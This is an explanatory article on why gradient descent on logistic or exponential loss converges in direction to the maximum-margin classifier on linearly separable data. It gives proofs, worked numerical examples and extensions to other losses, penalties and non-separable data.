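# The implicit bias of gradient descent toward maximum-margin classifiers on separable data

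## What are separable data, margins and the logistic loss?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. If one linear classifier labels a training set without error, infinitely many others do too, because a boundary that touches no example can tilt slightly without changing any label. Common loss functions do not by themselves determine which of these classifiers is learned. But under gradient descent, the standard procedure for lowering a loss, the direction of the weights approaches that of the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training example. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for the logistic loss and related losses.

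Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) asks the general question of which solution gradient descent finds among all those with zero training error. Zhao also warns that the term does not imply praise, since an algorithm can have a definite bias that is bad for the data at hand.

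### Signed examples and margins

A training set consists of n inputs x, each a list of d numbers, with labels y equal to +1 or -1. The classifier has a weight vector w, also of d numbers. It computes the score w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, and predicts the label +1 or -1 that matches its sign. Inputs with a score of zero form the boundary, a hyperplane through the origin (a line when d = 2).

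The signed example z = yx is the input multiplied by its label. A classifier w predicts the label correctly exactly when w·z > 0, whichever class the example belongs to. The number w·z is the margin of the example. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin, and any such w is a separator.

The vector w = (1, 0) gives the signed examples (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) margins of 0.5 and 1.5, so it separates them, as does every vector within about 63 degrees of the direction (1, 1). Doubling w doubles both margins without moving the boundary, so we can't rank these classifiers by their raw margins. Dividing by the length of w removes this dependence on scale and gives w·z/‖w‖, the distance from the example z to the boundary. The normalized margin of w is the smallest of these distances over the training set. For (1, 0), it is 0.5. The vector (1, 1) has length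 √2 and gives both examples a margin of 2, so its normalized margin is √2, or about 1.41.

The direction with the largest normalized margin is the maximum-margin classifier. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) calls this largest normalized margin the degree of separability, and notes that it equals the size of the smallest perturbation that would make the data non-separable. Length here means Euclidean length. Other norms give other maximum-margin classifiers, which become relevant with other optimizers.

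Many textbook classifiers add an intercept b to the score so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. Soudry and colleagues omit it. Appending a constant 1 to every input restores the intercept, and the theory then holds in the enlarged space. But the maximum-margin problem in that space minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine does not penalize b, so the two classifiers generally differ.

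### When data are separable

High-dimensional data can be separable even when the labels are random, so separability does not show that the features predict the labels. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, the equations w·x = y have a solution for every choice of labels, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) points out.

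Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall a classical result of Thomas Cover about labels that are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs. Under some conditions on the distribution of the inputs, as the numbers of features and examples both grow, the data are almost surely separable if the ratio of features to examples is above 1/2, and almost surely not if it is below. Candès and Sur then derived the threshold for Gaussian inputs whose labels do depend on the features. The threshold falls towards zero as this dependence strengthens, and it is also lower when the classes are imbalanced. When the labels don't depend on the features but 90% of them are the same, the predicted threshold is 0.255. In simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, every data set with a ratio above 0.28 was separable and none with a ratio below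 0.24 was.

So the training data will often be separable for a model with many features per example, whether or not the model has learned a real pattern. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the training data but only some do well on new data, and the training algorithm determines which one the model learns.

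### The logistic and exponential losses

Counting errors gives a training algorithm nothing to follow, because the count stays flat almost everywhere as w changes. Training therefore lowers a smooth loss ℓ(u) of the margin u, summed over the examples:

L(w) = ℓ(w·z₁) + … + ℓ(w·zₙ).

The logistic loss is ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(-u)), where u is the margin. It comes from a probability model in which the correct label has probability 1/(1 + exp(-u)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The exponential loss is ℓ(u) = exp(-u). The two losses differ greatly on badly misclassified examples. At a margin of -5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. They are nearly equal when the margin is large and positive, and at a margin of 5 both are about 0.0067. The theory relies on this shared exponential tail, meaning that both losses fall like exp(-u) as the margin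 grows. Researchers therefore often prove results first for the exponential loss, where the algebra is simpler.

Gradient descent starts from some w(0) and repeats the step

w(t+1) = w(t) - η∇L(w(t)),

where the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the step size η > 0 sets how far each step goes. (Some papers average the loss over examples instead of summing it, which only rescales η.) For the exponential loss the step has a form worth writing out:

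w(t+1) = w(t) + η [exp(-w(t)·z₁) z₁ + … + exp(-w(t)·zₙ) zₙ].

Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the signed examples to w, with the largest weights on the examples with the smallest margins. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, instead because it is easier to analyse.

### Why no finite minimizer exists

Multiplying a separator by a number c > 1 multiplies every margin by c. Both losses fall as a margin grows, so L falls too, and it approaches zero as c goes to infinity. No finite w minimizes L, because the loss at any finite w is a sum of positive numbers, and a separator scaled up far enough has a lower loss.

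Soudry and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradient, and their argument also shows how gradient descent behaves. Let v be any separator. Then v·∇L(w) is the sum of ℓ′(w·z)(v·z) over the examples. Since ℓ′ is always negative and v·z is always positive, the sum is negative, so the gradient cannot be zero at any w. Gradient descent with small enough steps still makes the gradient converge to zero, which on separable data requires w and every margin to grow without bound.

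Statisticians had long known the phenomenon as a nuisance. Fitting a logistic regression by maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing the logistic loss. Candès and Sur cite a theorem of Albert and Anderson that the maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero w gets at least one example strictly wrong. The estimate therefore doesn't exist when the data are separable, or in the borderline case where some nonzero w gets nothing wrong but leaves some examples exactly on the boundary.

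The two-point example shows that the value of the loss alone doesn't identify a good direction, because the loss also depends on the vector's length. At length 10, the poor separator along (1, 0) has an exponential loss of about 0.0067, while the diagonal one, with its larger margin, has a loss of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the poor separator's length increases to 30, its loss drops to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, below that of the diagonal at length 10. The loss approaches zero along every separating direction as the vector gets longer.

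Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, separates the length of w from its direction by writing w(t) = r(t)u(t), where r is the length and u is a unit vector. The length r grows without bound, so only u can converge, and u alone determines the predicted labels.

### The contrast with least squares

Linear regression with the squared loss raises a similar question that is much easier to answer. The loss is the sum of (w·x - y)² over the training examples, and when there are more features than examples, infinitely many w usually have zero loss. These w are finite vectors, and gradient descent can converge to one of them.

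Gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero, finds the shortest zero-loss solution. The gradient is always a linear combination of the inputs x, so the weights are too. Let w be the zero-loss solution of this form. Any other solution is w + q, where q·x = 0 for every input x, so q is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w + q‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖q‖², so every other solution is longer than w.

Zhao gives an example that can be checked by hand, the single equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1/2) solve it. Gradient descent from zero can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it reaches the line of solutions at (1/5, 2/5), the solution with the smallest squared length, 1/5. Ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on ‖w‖², tends to the same point as the penalty goes to zero.

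Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) state in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution closest to its starting point, whatever the step size. They also distinguish two families of losses. Losses like the squared loss have their minimum at a finite prediction, so one can study the limit point of w. The logistic loss and others like it keep decreasing without reaching a minimum, so w has no limit point and one studies its limit direction instead. Since the length of w then goes to infinity, "shortest solution" has no meaning, and separable classification needs another way to define which separator is smallest.

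### The hard-margin problem

That other way is older than the question. The scale of a separator is arbitrary, so fix it by requiring the smallest margin to be exactly 1. The normalized margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making it large means making w short. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, used this exchange to turn margin maximization into a standard optimization problem:

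minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·z ≥ 1 for every signed example z.

This is the hard-margin support vector machine, here without an intercept. "Hard" means that no example may violate its constraint. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) named the examples that meet the constraint with equality, w·z = 1, support vectors. They are the examples closest to the boundary, and they determine the solution, which does not change if any of the other examples are removed.

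A vector w solves the problem exactly when it satisfies these conditions:

- Every example has a margin of at least 1.
- w is a sum of the signed examples, each multiplied by a weight α that is zero or positive.
- Any example with a margin above 1 has weight zero.

The numbers α are the dual weights. In plain words, the solution is a blend of the support vectors alone, with no negative ingredients.

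A vector w that meets the conditions is the unique shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. To see why, let v be any vector that gives every example such a margin. Since w is the α-weighted sum of the examples, v·w is the α-weighted sum of the margins v·z, which is at least the sum of the α's. For w itself, the examples with positive weight have a margin of exactly 1, so w·w equals the sum of the α's. Hence v·w ≥ ‖w‖². A dot product never exceeds the product of the lengths, so ‖v‖ ≥ ‖w‖, with equality only if v = w. It also follows that the dual weights add up to ‖w‖², a useful check that Boser and colleagues record.

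For the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5). Both margins are 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so both points are support vectors. A dual weight of 1/4 on each point gives w = (0.5, 1.5)/4 + (1.5, 0.5)/4 = (0.5, 0.5). The weights add up to 1/2, which is ‖w‖². The length of w is 1/√2, so the normalized margin is √2, the value found earlier for the diagonal.

Adding a third signed example, (3, 0), does not change the hard-margin solution, because its margin under w = (0.5, 0.5) is 1.5 and its dual weight is therefore zero. It does change the least-squares solution with a target score of 1 for all three examples, to roughly (0.36, 0.58), because the squared loss penalizes scores above the target as well as below it. The normalized margin of that classifier is only about 1.21. The maximum-margin classifier's insensitivity to easy examples has a drawback, which Boser and colleagues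 illustrate with an outlier near the boundary. The outlier has little effect on a squared-error classifier but shifts the maximum-margin boundary substantially. They counted this as an advantage, since such a point gets a large dual weight, so a person can inspect it and remove it.

The third example also breaks a symmetry. With only two points, gradient descent from zero moves along the diagonal, so it has the maximum-margin direction after one step. When the third point is included, the first step on the exponential loss follows the sum of the examples, (5, 2), which is about 23 degrees from the diagonal. That direction already classifies all three points correctly, with a normalized margin of about 1.02 where the maximum is 1.41, so any later turn towards the diagonal happens with no training errors left to correct.

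## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

In the three-point example, gradient descent does complete the turn towards the diagonal. The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues establishes the same behaviour for every linearly separable data set. It assumes that:

- The data are linearly separable.
- The loss ℓ is positive and falls to zero as the margin grows. Its slope changes at most β times as fast as the margin does, and does not vanish for badly misclassified examples.
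- The slope has an exponential tail: for large margins u, -ℓ′(u) is close to exp(-u), with a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially.
- The step size η is below 2/(βσ²), where σ² is the largest value that the sum of (u·z)² over the examples takes for any unit vector u.

From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem and the residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost all data sets, the residual stays bounded. In either case log t outgrows it, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the maximum-margin direction.

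For the logistic loss β is 1/4, and for the two points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) σ² is 4, so any step size below 2 works. The exponential loss has no single β, because its slope changes faster and faster as the margin becomes more negative, but choosing η below 1/L(w(0)) keeps the steps small enough.

The limit direction depends on neither the starting point nor the step size. In least squares, the starting point matters because gradient descent converges to the zero-loss solution nearest to it. In classification, every gradient is a combination of the examples, so the component of w(0) perpendicular to all of them never changes. But the rest of w grows without bound, so this fixed component becomes negligible by comparison. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size, including ones large enough to make the loss oscillate.

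An explicit penalty was already known to have a similar effect. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and coauthors with showing in 2004 that when a loss of this type plus λ‖w‖² is minimized, the direction of the minimizer tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. The new theorem has no penalty, and it concerns the path of gradient descent instead of a sequence of minimizers.

### Why the smallest margins take over

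With a step size below the threshold, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖∇L‖². The total decrease can't exceed the starting loss, so the squared gradient norms have a finite sum. The gradient therefore tends to zero, which forces w and every margin to grow without bound. This part of the proof doesn't require the loss to be convex.

None of this settles the direction, since lengthening any separator also drives the loss to zero. To see why w turns, take the exponential loss and write the negative gradient as

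-∇L(w) = L(w) v, with v = q₁z₁ + … + qₙzₙ and qᵢ = exp(-w·zᵢ)/L(w).

The normalized weights q are positive and add up to 1, so v is a weighted average of the signed examples. Each step adds a multiple of this average to w.

Suppose for now that the direction of w converges to some unit vector, and that two examples have margins a and b under that vector, with a < b. The weight of the second example relative to the first is then roughly exp(-(b - a)‖w‖). The direction of w is still changing slightly, but this changes the exponent by an amount that grows more slowly than ‖w‖. The ratio therefore goes to zero as ‖w‖ grows, and in the limit only the examples with the smallest margin keep any share of the weight. If the loss instead fell like a power of the margin, the ratio would converge to a positive value.

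In the three-point example, the point (3, 0) should lose its influence. Under gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, it starts with a third of the total weight. Its share falls to about 10% at time 1, 4% at time 10 and 1.5% at time 100. The angle between w and the diagonal starts at 23 degrees and falls to about 12, 6 and 3 degrees at those same times.

Late steps are increasingly well approximated by sums of support vectors with positive coefficients. Because w grows without bound, the starting point and the early steps make up a vanishing fraction of it. The limit direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. If we rescale it so that its smallest margin is 1, every example has a margin of at least 1, and any example with a larger margin has coefficient zero. These conditions identify the hard-margin solution, so the rescaled limit is ŵ.

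### Why the length grows like log t

Suppose w already equals gŵ for some number g. Each support vector then has margin g, and the gradient is nearly proportional to exp(-g), so g grows at a rate proportional to exp(-g). This means exp(g) grows at a constant rate, so g equals log t plus a constant. Each additional unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before it.

With only the two points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), gradient flow from zero has the exact solution w(t) = ŵ log(1 + 4t), where ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). Soudry and colleagues ran gradient descent on these two points, their mirror images with the opposite label, and 12 random points farther from the boundary. The length of w grew logarithmically, as the theorem predicts, and the loss fell like 1/t.

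Bao gives a short proof of both growth rates that does not assume the direction has settled. Rescale the data so that no example is longer than 1, and let γ be the largest normalized margin that any direction achieves. The average v then has length at most 1, because it averages vectors of length at most 1, and at least γ, because its component along the maximum-margin direction is an average of numbers that are all at least γ.

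Under gradient flow, the loss L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² = L²‖v‖², so 1/L rises at the rate ‖v‖², which is between γ² and 1. Therefore 1/L grows in proportion to t, up to constant factors, and L falls like 1/t. When the loss is L, every margin is at least log(1/L). If the examples have length at most 1, no margin exceeds the length of w, so the length of w must grow at least as fast as log t.

### Why a limit must exist

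The argument about the smallest margins relies on the assumption that the direction of w converges, which the blog post *GD's implicit bias on separable data* acknowledges in a footnote. Without this assumption, the direction could in principle keep moving from one separator to another forever, with different examples closest to the boundary at different times.

The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* contain a half-page proof that rules this out for gradient flow. The proof tracks -log L(w), which behaves like a smoothed version of the smallest margin, m. The exponential loss L(w) is at least exp(-m), so m is at least -log L(w).

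As w moves, -log L(w) rises at the rate ‖∇L‖²/L. Since ‖∇L‖ = L‖v‖ and ‖v‖ is at least γ, this rate is at least γ‖∇L‖, which is γ times the speed of w. Every unit of distance that w travels therefore raises -log L(w) by at least γ. Starting from w = 0, where the loss is n, the distance travelled is at least ‖w‖. This gives

m ≥ -log L(w) ≥ γ‖w‖ - log n.

Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that the normalized margin is at least γ - (log n)/‖w‖. It can't exceed γ by definition, and ‖w‖ goes to infinity, so the normalized margin converges to γ. Only one direction has normalized margin γ, and the normalized margin varies continuously with direction, so the direction of w converges to that direction.

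Gradient descent takes finite steps, and each can overshoot slightly. *GD converges to max-margin solutions* (Wu, 2025) extends the argument to these steps by bounding the error of each one by a multiple of ‖∇L‖². The sum of these errors is finite, so it too becomes negligible when divided by ‖w‖.

### The full proof and the residual

Convergence of the margin identifies the limiting direction, but it does not show that w(t) stays within a bounded distance of ŵ log t. To prove that, Soudry and colleagues subtract the conjectured solution from w(t) and show that the remainder stays bounded. Their short proof for gradient flow on the exponential loss contains the main idea.

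Choose a fixed vector w̃ such that exp(-w̃·z) = α for every support vector z, where α is its dual weight in the hard-margin problem. For almost all data sets such a vector exists. Define the remainder

r(t) = w(t) - ŵ log t - w̃.

Half the rate of change of ‖r‖² is the dot product of r with its velocity. This velocity is the negative gradient of the loss minus ŵ/t. Since ŵ is the α-weighted sum of the support vectors, the dot product splits into one term per example.

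A support vector has margin 1 under ŵ, so its weight exp(-w·z) equals (α/t) exp(-r·z). Its term is therefore

(α/t) (exp(-r·z) - 1) (r·z).

This is never positive, because the first bracket is negative when r·z is positive and positive when r·z is negative. The support vectors therefore pull the remainder back towards zero or leave it unchanged. If w has gone too far in the direction of one support vector, that example's margin is too large, so its weight drops and the margins of the other support vectors catch up.

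All the other examples have margins of at least some θ > 1 under ŵ. Each contributes a term that is at most a constant times 1/t^θ, because u exp(-u) never exceeds 1. These terms can increase the length of r, but their integral over all later times is finite because θ > 1. The length of r therefore stays bounded, and so does the residual ρ(t) = w̃ + r(t). In the three-point example, θ is 1.5, the margin of (3, 0) under ŵ.

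The general proof has to control three further errors. Finite steps add squared-gradient terms and replace 1/t with log(t + 1) - log t, which differs from 1/t by order 1/t². The logistic loss is only approximately exponential, which adds terms that shrink faster than 1/t by some power of t. All three errors have finite sums, so the conclusion still holds.

A companion theorem identifies the limit of the residual when the support vectors span the same space as the whole data set. For almost all such data sets, ρ(t) converges to the vector w̃ that satisfies

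η exp(-w̃·z) = α for every support vector z.

Late in training, each support vector enters the gradient step with a coefficient of about α/t, so its share of the gradient converges to its share of the dual weights.

For example, the signed examples (-1, 1) and (3, 1) have the hard-margin solution ŵ = (0, 1), with dual weights 3/4 and 1/4. With η = 1, the equation gives w̃ of about (0.27, 0.56), so w(t) is approximately (0.27, log t + 0.56). The first coordinate stays near 0.27, so the direction converges to (0, 1) only because the second coordinate keeps growing. At t = 1,000 the direction is still about 2 degrees away. The ratio of the two examples' margins tends to 1, but their difference stays at about log 3, or 1.1. The example with the larger dual weight has the smaller margin.

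The same equation shows why the step size does not affect the limiting direction. Doubling η adds log 2 to the margin of every support vector, just as doubling t would. The starting point has even less effect, since it does not change the limit of the residual within the space that the examples span.

If the support vectors span a smaller space than the data, the equation leaves part of w̃ undetermined. The residual stays bounded, but in directions outside the support vectors' span it can depend on the starting point and on what the other examples contributed early in training.

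### Degenerate data

The equation for w̃ has no solution when a support vector has dual weight zero, because an exponential would have to equal zero. Such an example is as close to the maximum-margin boundary as the other support vectors, but its weight is zero whenever ŵ is written as a nonnegative combination of support vectors.

The signed examples (0, 1) and (1, 1) form the simplest case. The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (0, 1), which gives both a margin of exactly 1, but the first example alone produces ŵ and the second has dual weight zero. The second example nevertheless keeps pushing w to the right. If the first coordinate of w stayed bounded, the second example's weight would shrink only like 1/t, and the pushes would add up to a multiple of log t. So the first coordinate must grow, and as it grows it reduces the pushes. Gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss follows the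 curve

exp(w₁) + w₁ = w₂ + 1.

Since w₂ grows like log t, w₁ grows like log log t. The direction still converges to (0, 1), but at t = 1,000,000 it is about 10 degrees away.

Soudry and colleagues handle the general case by solving a sequence of hard-margin problems. The first uses the support vectors that have dual weight zero in every solution, after removing their components in the span of the other support vectors. Its solution, multiplied by log log t, is added to w(t). If some of these examples again have dual weight zero in every solution, they go through the same step and add a term in log log log t, and so on until no such examples are left. In the two-point case, removing the component of (1, 1) along (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), which is the direction of the slow drift.

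Data drawn from a probability density are degenerate with probability zero. For almost all data sets, the dual weights of the support vectors are ratios of polynomials in the entries of those vectors. A dual weight can be zero only where its numerator is zero, and the set of such points has zero volume. Features that take only a few values, such as yes-or-no answers, don't come from a density, so exact ties like the one above can occur.

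In their 2018 conference paper, Soudry and colleagues stated the theorem only for almost all separable data sets. Their journal version covers every separable data set. While they were preparing it, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) independently proved the remaining cases in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*. Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the distance to the limit direction is looser, of order √(log log t/log t) rather than log log t/log t, but their analysis also describes the path of gradient descent when the data are not separable.

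### The example weights solve a problem of their own

These proofs all track how w changes during training. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) instead track the normalized weights q, and show that gradient descent on w also solves an optimization problem in q, although it isn't set up to do so.

That problem is to find the weighted average of the signed examples with the smallest length:

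minimize f(q) = ½‖q₁z₁ + … + qₙzₙ‖² over weights q that are zero or positive and add up to 1.

Geometrically, the task is to find the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the signed examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The distance to that point is γ, the largest normalized margin. No weighted average of the signed examples can be shorter than γ, by the argument about v. Dividing the dual weights α by their sum, ‖ŵ‖², gives the weighted average ŵ/‖ŵ‖², whose length is 1/‖ŵ‖ = γ. This average is therefore the closest point, and it lies along the maximum-margin direction.

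For the three-point example, the hull is a triangle. Its closest point to the origin is (1, 1), which is halfway between the two support vectors and √2 from the origin. Gradient descent from zero starts with equal weights on the three points, so v begins at the triangle's centre, (5/3, 2/3), about 1.80 from the origin. For v to reach (1, 1), the weight on (3, 0) must fall to zero.

A step of gradient descent changes the weights in a simple way. The step adds η̂v to w, where η̂ = ηL(w), so the margin of example zᵢ rises by η̂ zᵢ·v. Its new weight is therefore proportional to

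qᵢ exp(-η̂ zᵢ·v).

Weight shifts from examples that agree strongly with the current average to those that agree with it less. This rule is called mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that uses a non-Euclidean measure of distance. Here the distance is the relative entropy D(p, q), the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when the weights p and q are equal.

Ji and Telgarsky's main inequality compares the weights q(t) after t steps with any fixed set of weights p. If no example is longer than 1 and η̂ is at most 1, then

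η̂(t) [f(q(t+1)) - f(p)] ≤ D(p, q(t)) - D(p, q(t+1)).

If p is an optimal set of weights, the left side is the step size times the amount by which f exceeds its minimum. The right side is the progress the step makes towards p. So as long as f is above its minimum, each step must bring q closer to p in relative entropy.

The inequality holds because the steps are too short to overshoot. Mirror descent chooses the new weights by minimizing a linear approximation of f plus a penalty, which is the relative entropy between the new and old weights divided by η̂. That relative entropy is at least half the square of the total change in the weights. When the examples have length at most 1, the error of the linear approximation is at most half that square, so the penalty is at least as large as the error.

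The same reasoning shows that f never increases from one step to the next. Adding up the inequality over the first t steps makes the terms on the right cancel in pairs, which leaves

f(q(t)) - f(p) ≤ D(p, q(0)) / (η̂(0) + … + η̂(t-1)).

When w starts at zero, the initial weights are equal, so the numerator is at most log n. With a constant step size η, each η̂ is proportional to the loss, which falls like 1/t. The denominator therefore grows like log t, and because it goes to infinity, f(q(t)) converges to its minimum, γ²/2.

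The last step is to go from the weights q to the direction of w. The hull has only one closest point to the origin, because the midpoint of two different closest points would be closer. So the averages v converge to that point, which lies along the maximum-margin direction. The vector w is its starting value plus the sum of all the steps η̂v. The directions of these steps approach the maximum-margin direction and their total length is infinite, so the direction of w approaches it too.

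This proof does not assume that a limit exists, and it needs no separate treatment of degenerate data, where some support vector has dual weight zero. It also extends beyond the exponential loss. Ji and Telgarsky show that the direction of w still converges to the one given by the shortest average for a wide class of losses that fall to zero, including some that fall only like a power of the margin. The set of weights q over which the minimum is taken depends on the loss, and for losses without an exponential tail the resulting direction need not be the maximum-margin one.

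## Which conditions does the result need?

The result needs linearly separable data and a loss that falls fast enough as the margin grows. A fixed penalty on the length of w changes the limit, but momentum and random sampling of examples appear not to. Adding an intercept or a third class leads to a slightly different maximum-margin problem.

### How fast the loss must fall

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires a slope close to exp(-u) at large margins. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) weakens this condition for almost all separable data sets. The slope only has to fall faster than every power of the margin, so for any M, -ℓ′(u) is eventually below 1/u^M. Slopes of size exp(-u^ν) qualify for every positive ν, and so does u^(-log u), which decays much more slowly. A technical condition excludes oscillating tails. The 2019 theorem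 also assumes that w and the gradient both converge in direction, but Nacson and colleagues prove the result without this assumption for slopes of size exp(-u^ν) with ν above 1/4.

The three-point example shows why power-law decay of the loss is the dividing line. When w = gŵ, the two support vectors have margin g and the point (3, 0) has margin 1.5g. The gradient weights each point by the size of the loss's slope at that point's margin.

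- With the exponential loss, the weight of (3, 0) relative to a support vector is exp(-0.5g). This is about 0.0067 at g = 10 and 0.000045 at g = 20.
- With a loss that falls like 1/u, the slope has size 1/u², so the relative weight is 1/1.5², or about 0.44, at every g.

For a general loss, the size of the slope at margin u can be written as exp(-f(u)). If two examples have margins ag and bg, with a < b, the easier one has weight exp(-[f(bg) - f(ag)]) relative to the harder one. If u f′(u) goes to infinity, then for any M, f′(u) eventually exceeds M/u. Integrating from ag to bg shows that f(bg) - f(ag) eventually exceeds M log(b/a), so the relative weight goes to zero as g grows. If the slope follows a power law, f(u) is p log u plus a constant, so the difference is always p log(b/a) and the relative weight stays at (a/b)^p.

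Gradient descent on a power-law loss still converges in direction, as Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*. For a loss that equals 1/u at large margins, the limit is the direction of the vector w that minimizes the sum of 1/(w·z) among vectors of a given length. In the three-point example, this direction is about 8 degrees from the diagonal, and its normalized margin is about 1.30, compared with a maximum of 1.41. The point (3, 0) keeps about 14% of the total weight however long training lasts.

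The gap can be much larger when easy examples are numerous. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 copies of the signed example (1, 0) and a single (0, 1). The maximum-margin direction is the diagonal, with a normalized margin of 0.71, however many copies there are. Under the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero gives w(t) = (log(1 + 1000t), log(1 + t)). The copies add at most log 1000, or about 6.9, to the first coordinate, an amount that becomes negligible as both coordinates grow. Under the 1/u loss, the limit direction is proportional to (1, 0.1), so the single example has a normalized margin of only 0.10.

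For a loss that equals u^(-b) at large margins u, Ji and colleagues construct data sets of n examples whose maximum normalized margin stays constant as n grows, while the margin that gradient descent reaches shrinks like n^(-1/(b+1)). However, if every example has norm at most 1 and the loss is convex and decreases to zero, then any limit direction has a normalized margin of at least γ²/(2n), where γ is the maximum normalized margin, so it still classifies every training example correctly.

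Ji and colleagues also construct a smooth, convex loss for which the direction of gradient descent has no limit. The loss switches between exp(-u) and 1/u infinitely often, with the switches placed so that the direction keeps oscillating.

The result also fails for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - u), because this loss is exactly zero once every margin is at least 1. At that point the gradient is zero and training stops. Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent then typically ends at a finite w that depends on the starting point.

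### Vanishing and fixed penalties

Rosset and coauthors' result on a vanishing penalty λ‖w‖² also depends on the tail of the loss. It requires ℓ((1 - ε)u)/ℓ(u) to tend to infinity as u does, for every ε between 0 and 1.

The penalized minimizer has the lowest loss of any vector of its length, B, and B goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. At length B, the maximum-margin direction gives every example a margin of at least Bγ, so its loss is at most nℓ(Bγ). A direction with normalized margin below (1 - ε)γ gives at least one example a margin below (1 - ε)Bγ, so its loss is at least ℓ((1 - ε)Bγ). Under the condition, the ratio ℓ((1 - ε)Bγ)/ℓ(Bγ) grows without bound, so it eventually exceeds n, and the minimizer can't lie in the worse direction. For the 1/u loss, the ratio stays at 1/(1 - ε), and a large n can outweigh it, as happened with the 1,000 copies.

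Ji and colleagues linked these minimizers to gradient descent. They define w̄(B) as the lowest-loss vector of length at most B. As B increases, w̄(B) traces the regularization path, which depends on the data and the loss but not on any training algorithm. For every convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, and for small enough steps, gradient descent and the regularization path have the same limit direction if either has one. The result holds for any training set on which the loss has no finite minimizer.

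One half of the proof uses a standard property of gradient descent on convex functions. A step from w(t) to w(t+1) cannot increase the distance to any point whose loss is no higher than that of w(t+1). As long as the weights stay inside the ball of radius B, w̄(B) is such a point, so gradient descent never moves away from it. If gradient descent settled into a direction u while w̄(B) kept pointing elsewhere for arbitrarily large B, the weights would move outward almost along the line through u. They would pass close to the point on that line nearest to w̄(B) and then move away from w̄(B) until they reached length B, which contradicts this property.

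The theorem makes limits easier to calculate, because one can study a sequence of minimization problems and ignore the dynamics. Ji and colleagues obtained their results on power-law tails this way. But the theorem equates only the limits of the two paths. Ji and colleagues leave open how closely the paths agree when training stops early.

A penalty that stays fixed gives a different answer. The penalized loss has a finite minimizer, and at that point

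2λw = exp(-w·z₁) z₁ + … + exp(-w·zₙ) zₙ

for the exponential loss. Every weight on the right is positive, so the easy examples still influence the direction. In the three-point example, the minimizer is about 5.5 degrees from the diagonal when λ = 0.1 and about 0.8 degrees away when λ = 0.001. As λ becomes very large, w shrinks towards zero, the three weights become nearly equal, and the direction approaches that of the plain sum (5, 2), 23 degrees away. Soudry and colleagues make the general point in a footnote: with a penalty that does not vanish, the minimizer is generally not a maximum-margin solution. Practitioners often train with such a penalty, under the name weight decay.

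By contrast, the hinge loss doesn't select the maximum-margin classifier without a penalty, but with a small enough fixed penalty, its minimizer is exactly ŵ. The optimality condition requires 2λŵ to be a combination of support vectors with coefficients between 0 and 1. These coefficients are 2λ times the dual weights, so they lie in this range when λ is at most 1/(2α), where α is the largest dual weight.

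### Data that are not separable

When no linear classifier labels every example correctly, Ji and Telgarsky split the training set into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. The sum of these vectors, one for each such example, classifies the whole separable part correctly and gives every remaining example a score of zero. Any vector that classifies one of the remaining examples correctly misclassifies another of them.

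Let S be the span of the conflicting examples. Ji and Telgarsky prove, for the logistic and exponential losses, that the component of w inside S converges to a finite vector, the unique minimizer of the loss on the conflicting examples. The component perpendicular to S grows like log t, and its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction for the separable examples, computed after removing their components in S. So w approaches a ray that in general does not start at the origin.

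For example, suppose that the signed example (1, 0) occurs twice, and (-1, 0) and (1, 1) once each. The first three come from one input with contradictory labels. They span the horizontal axis, and the logistic loss on them is lowest at w₁ = log 2, where the model gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. The example (1, 1) is separable, because the vector (0, 1) gives it a positive margin and the others zero margin. The first weight therefore converges to log 2 while the second grows like log t, so the direction tends to (0, 1). Without the first three examples, the direction would tend to (1, 1).

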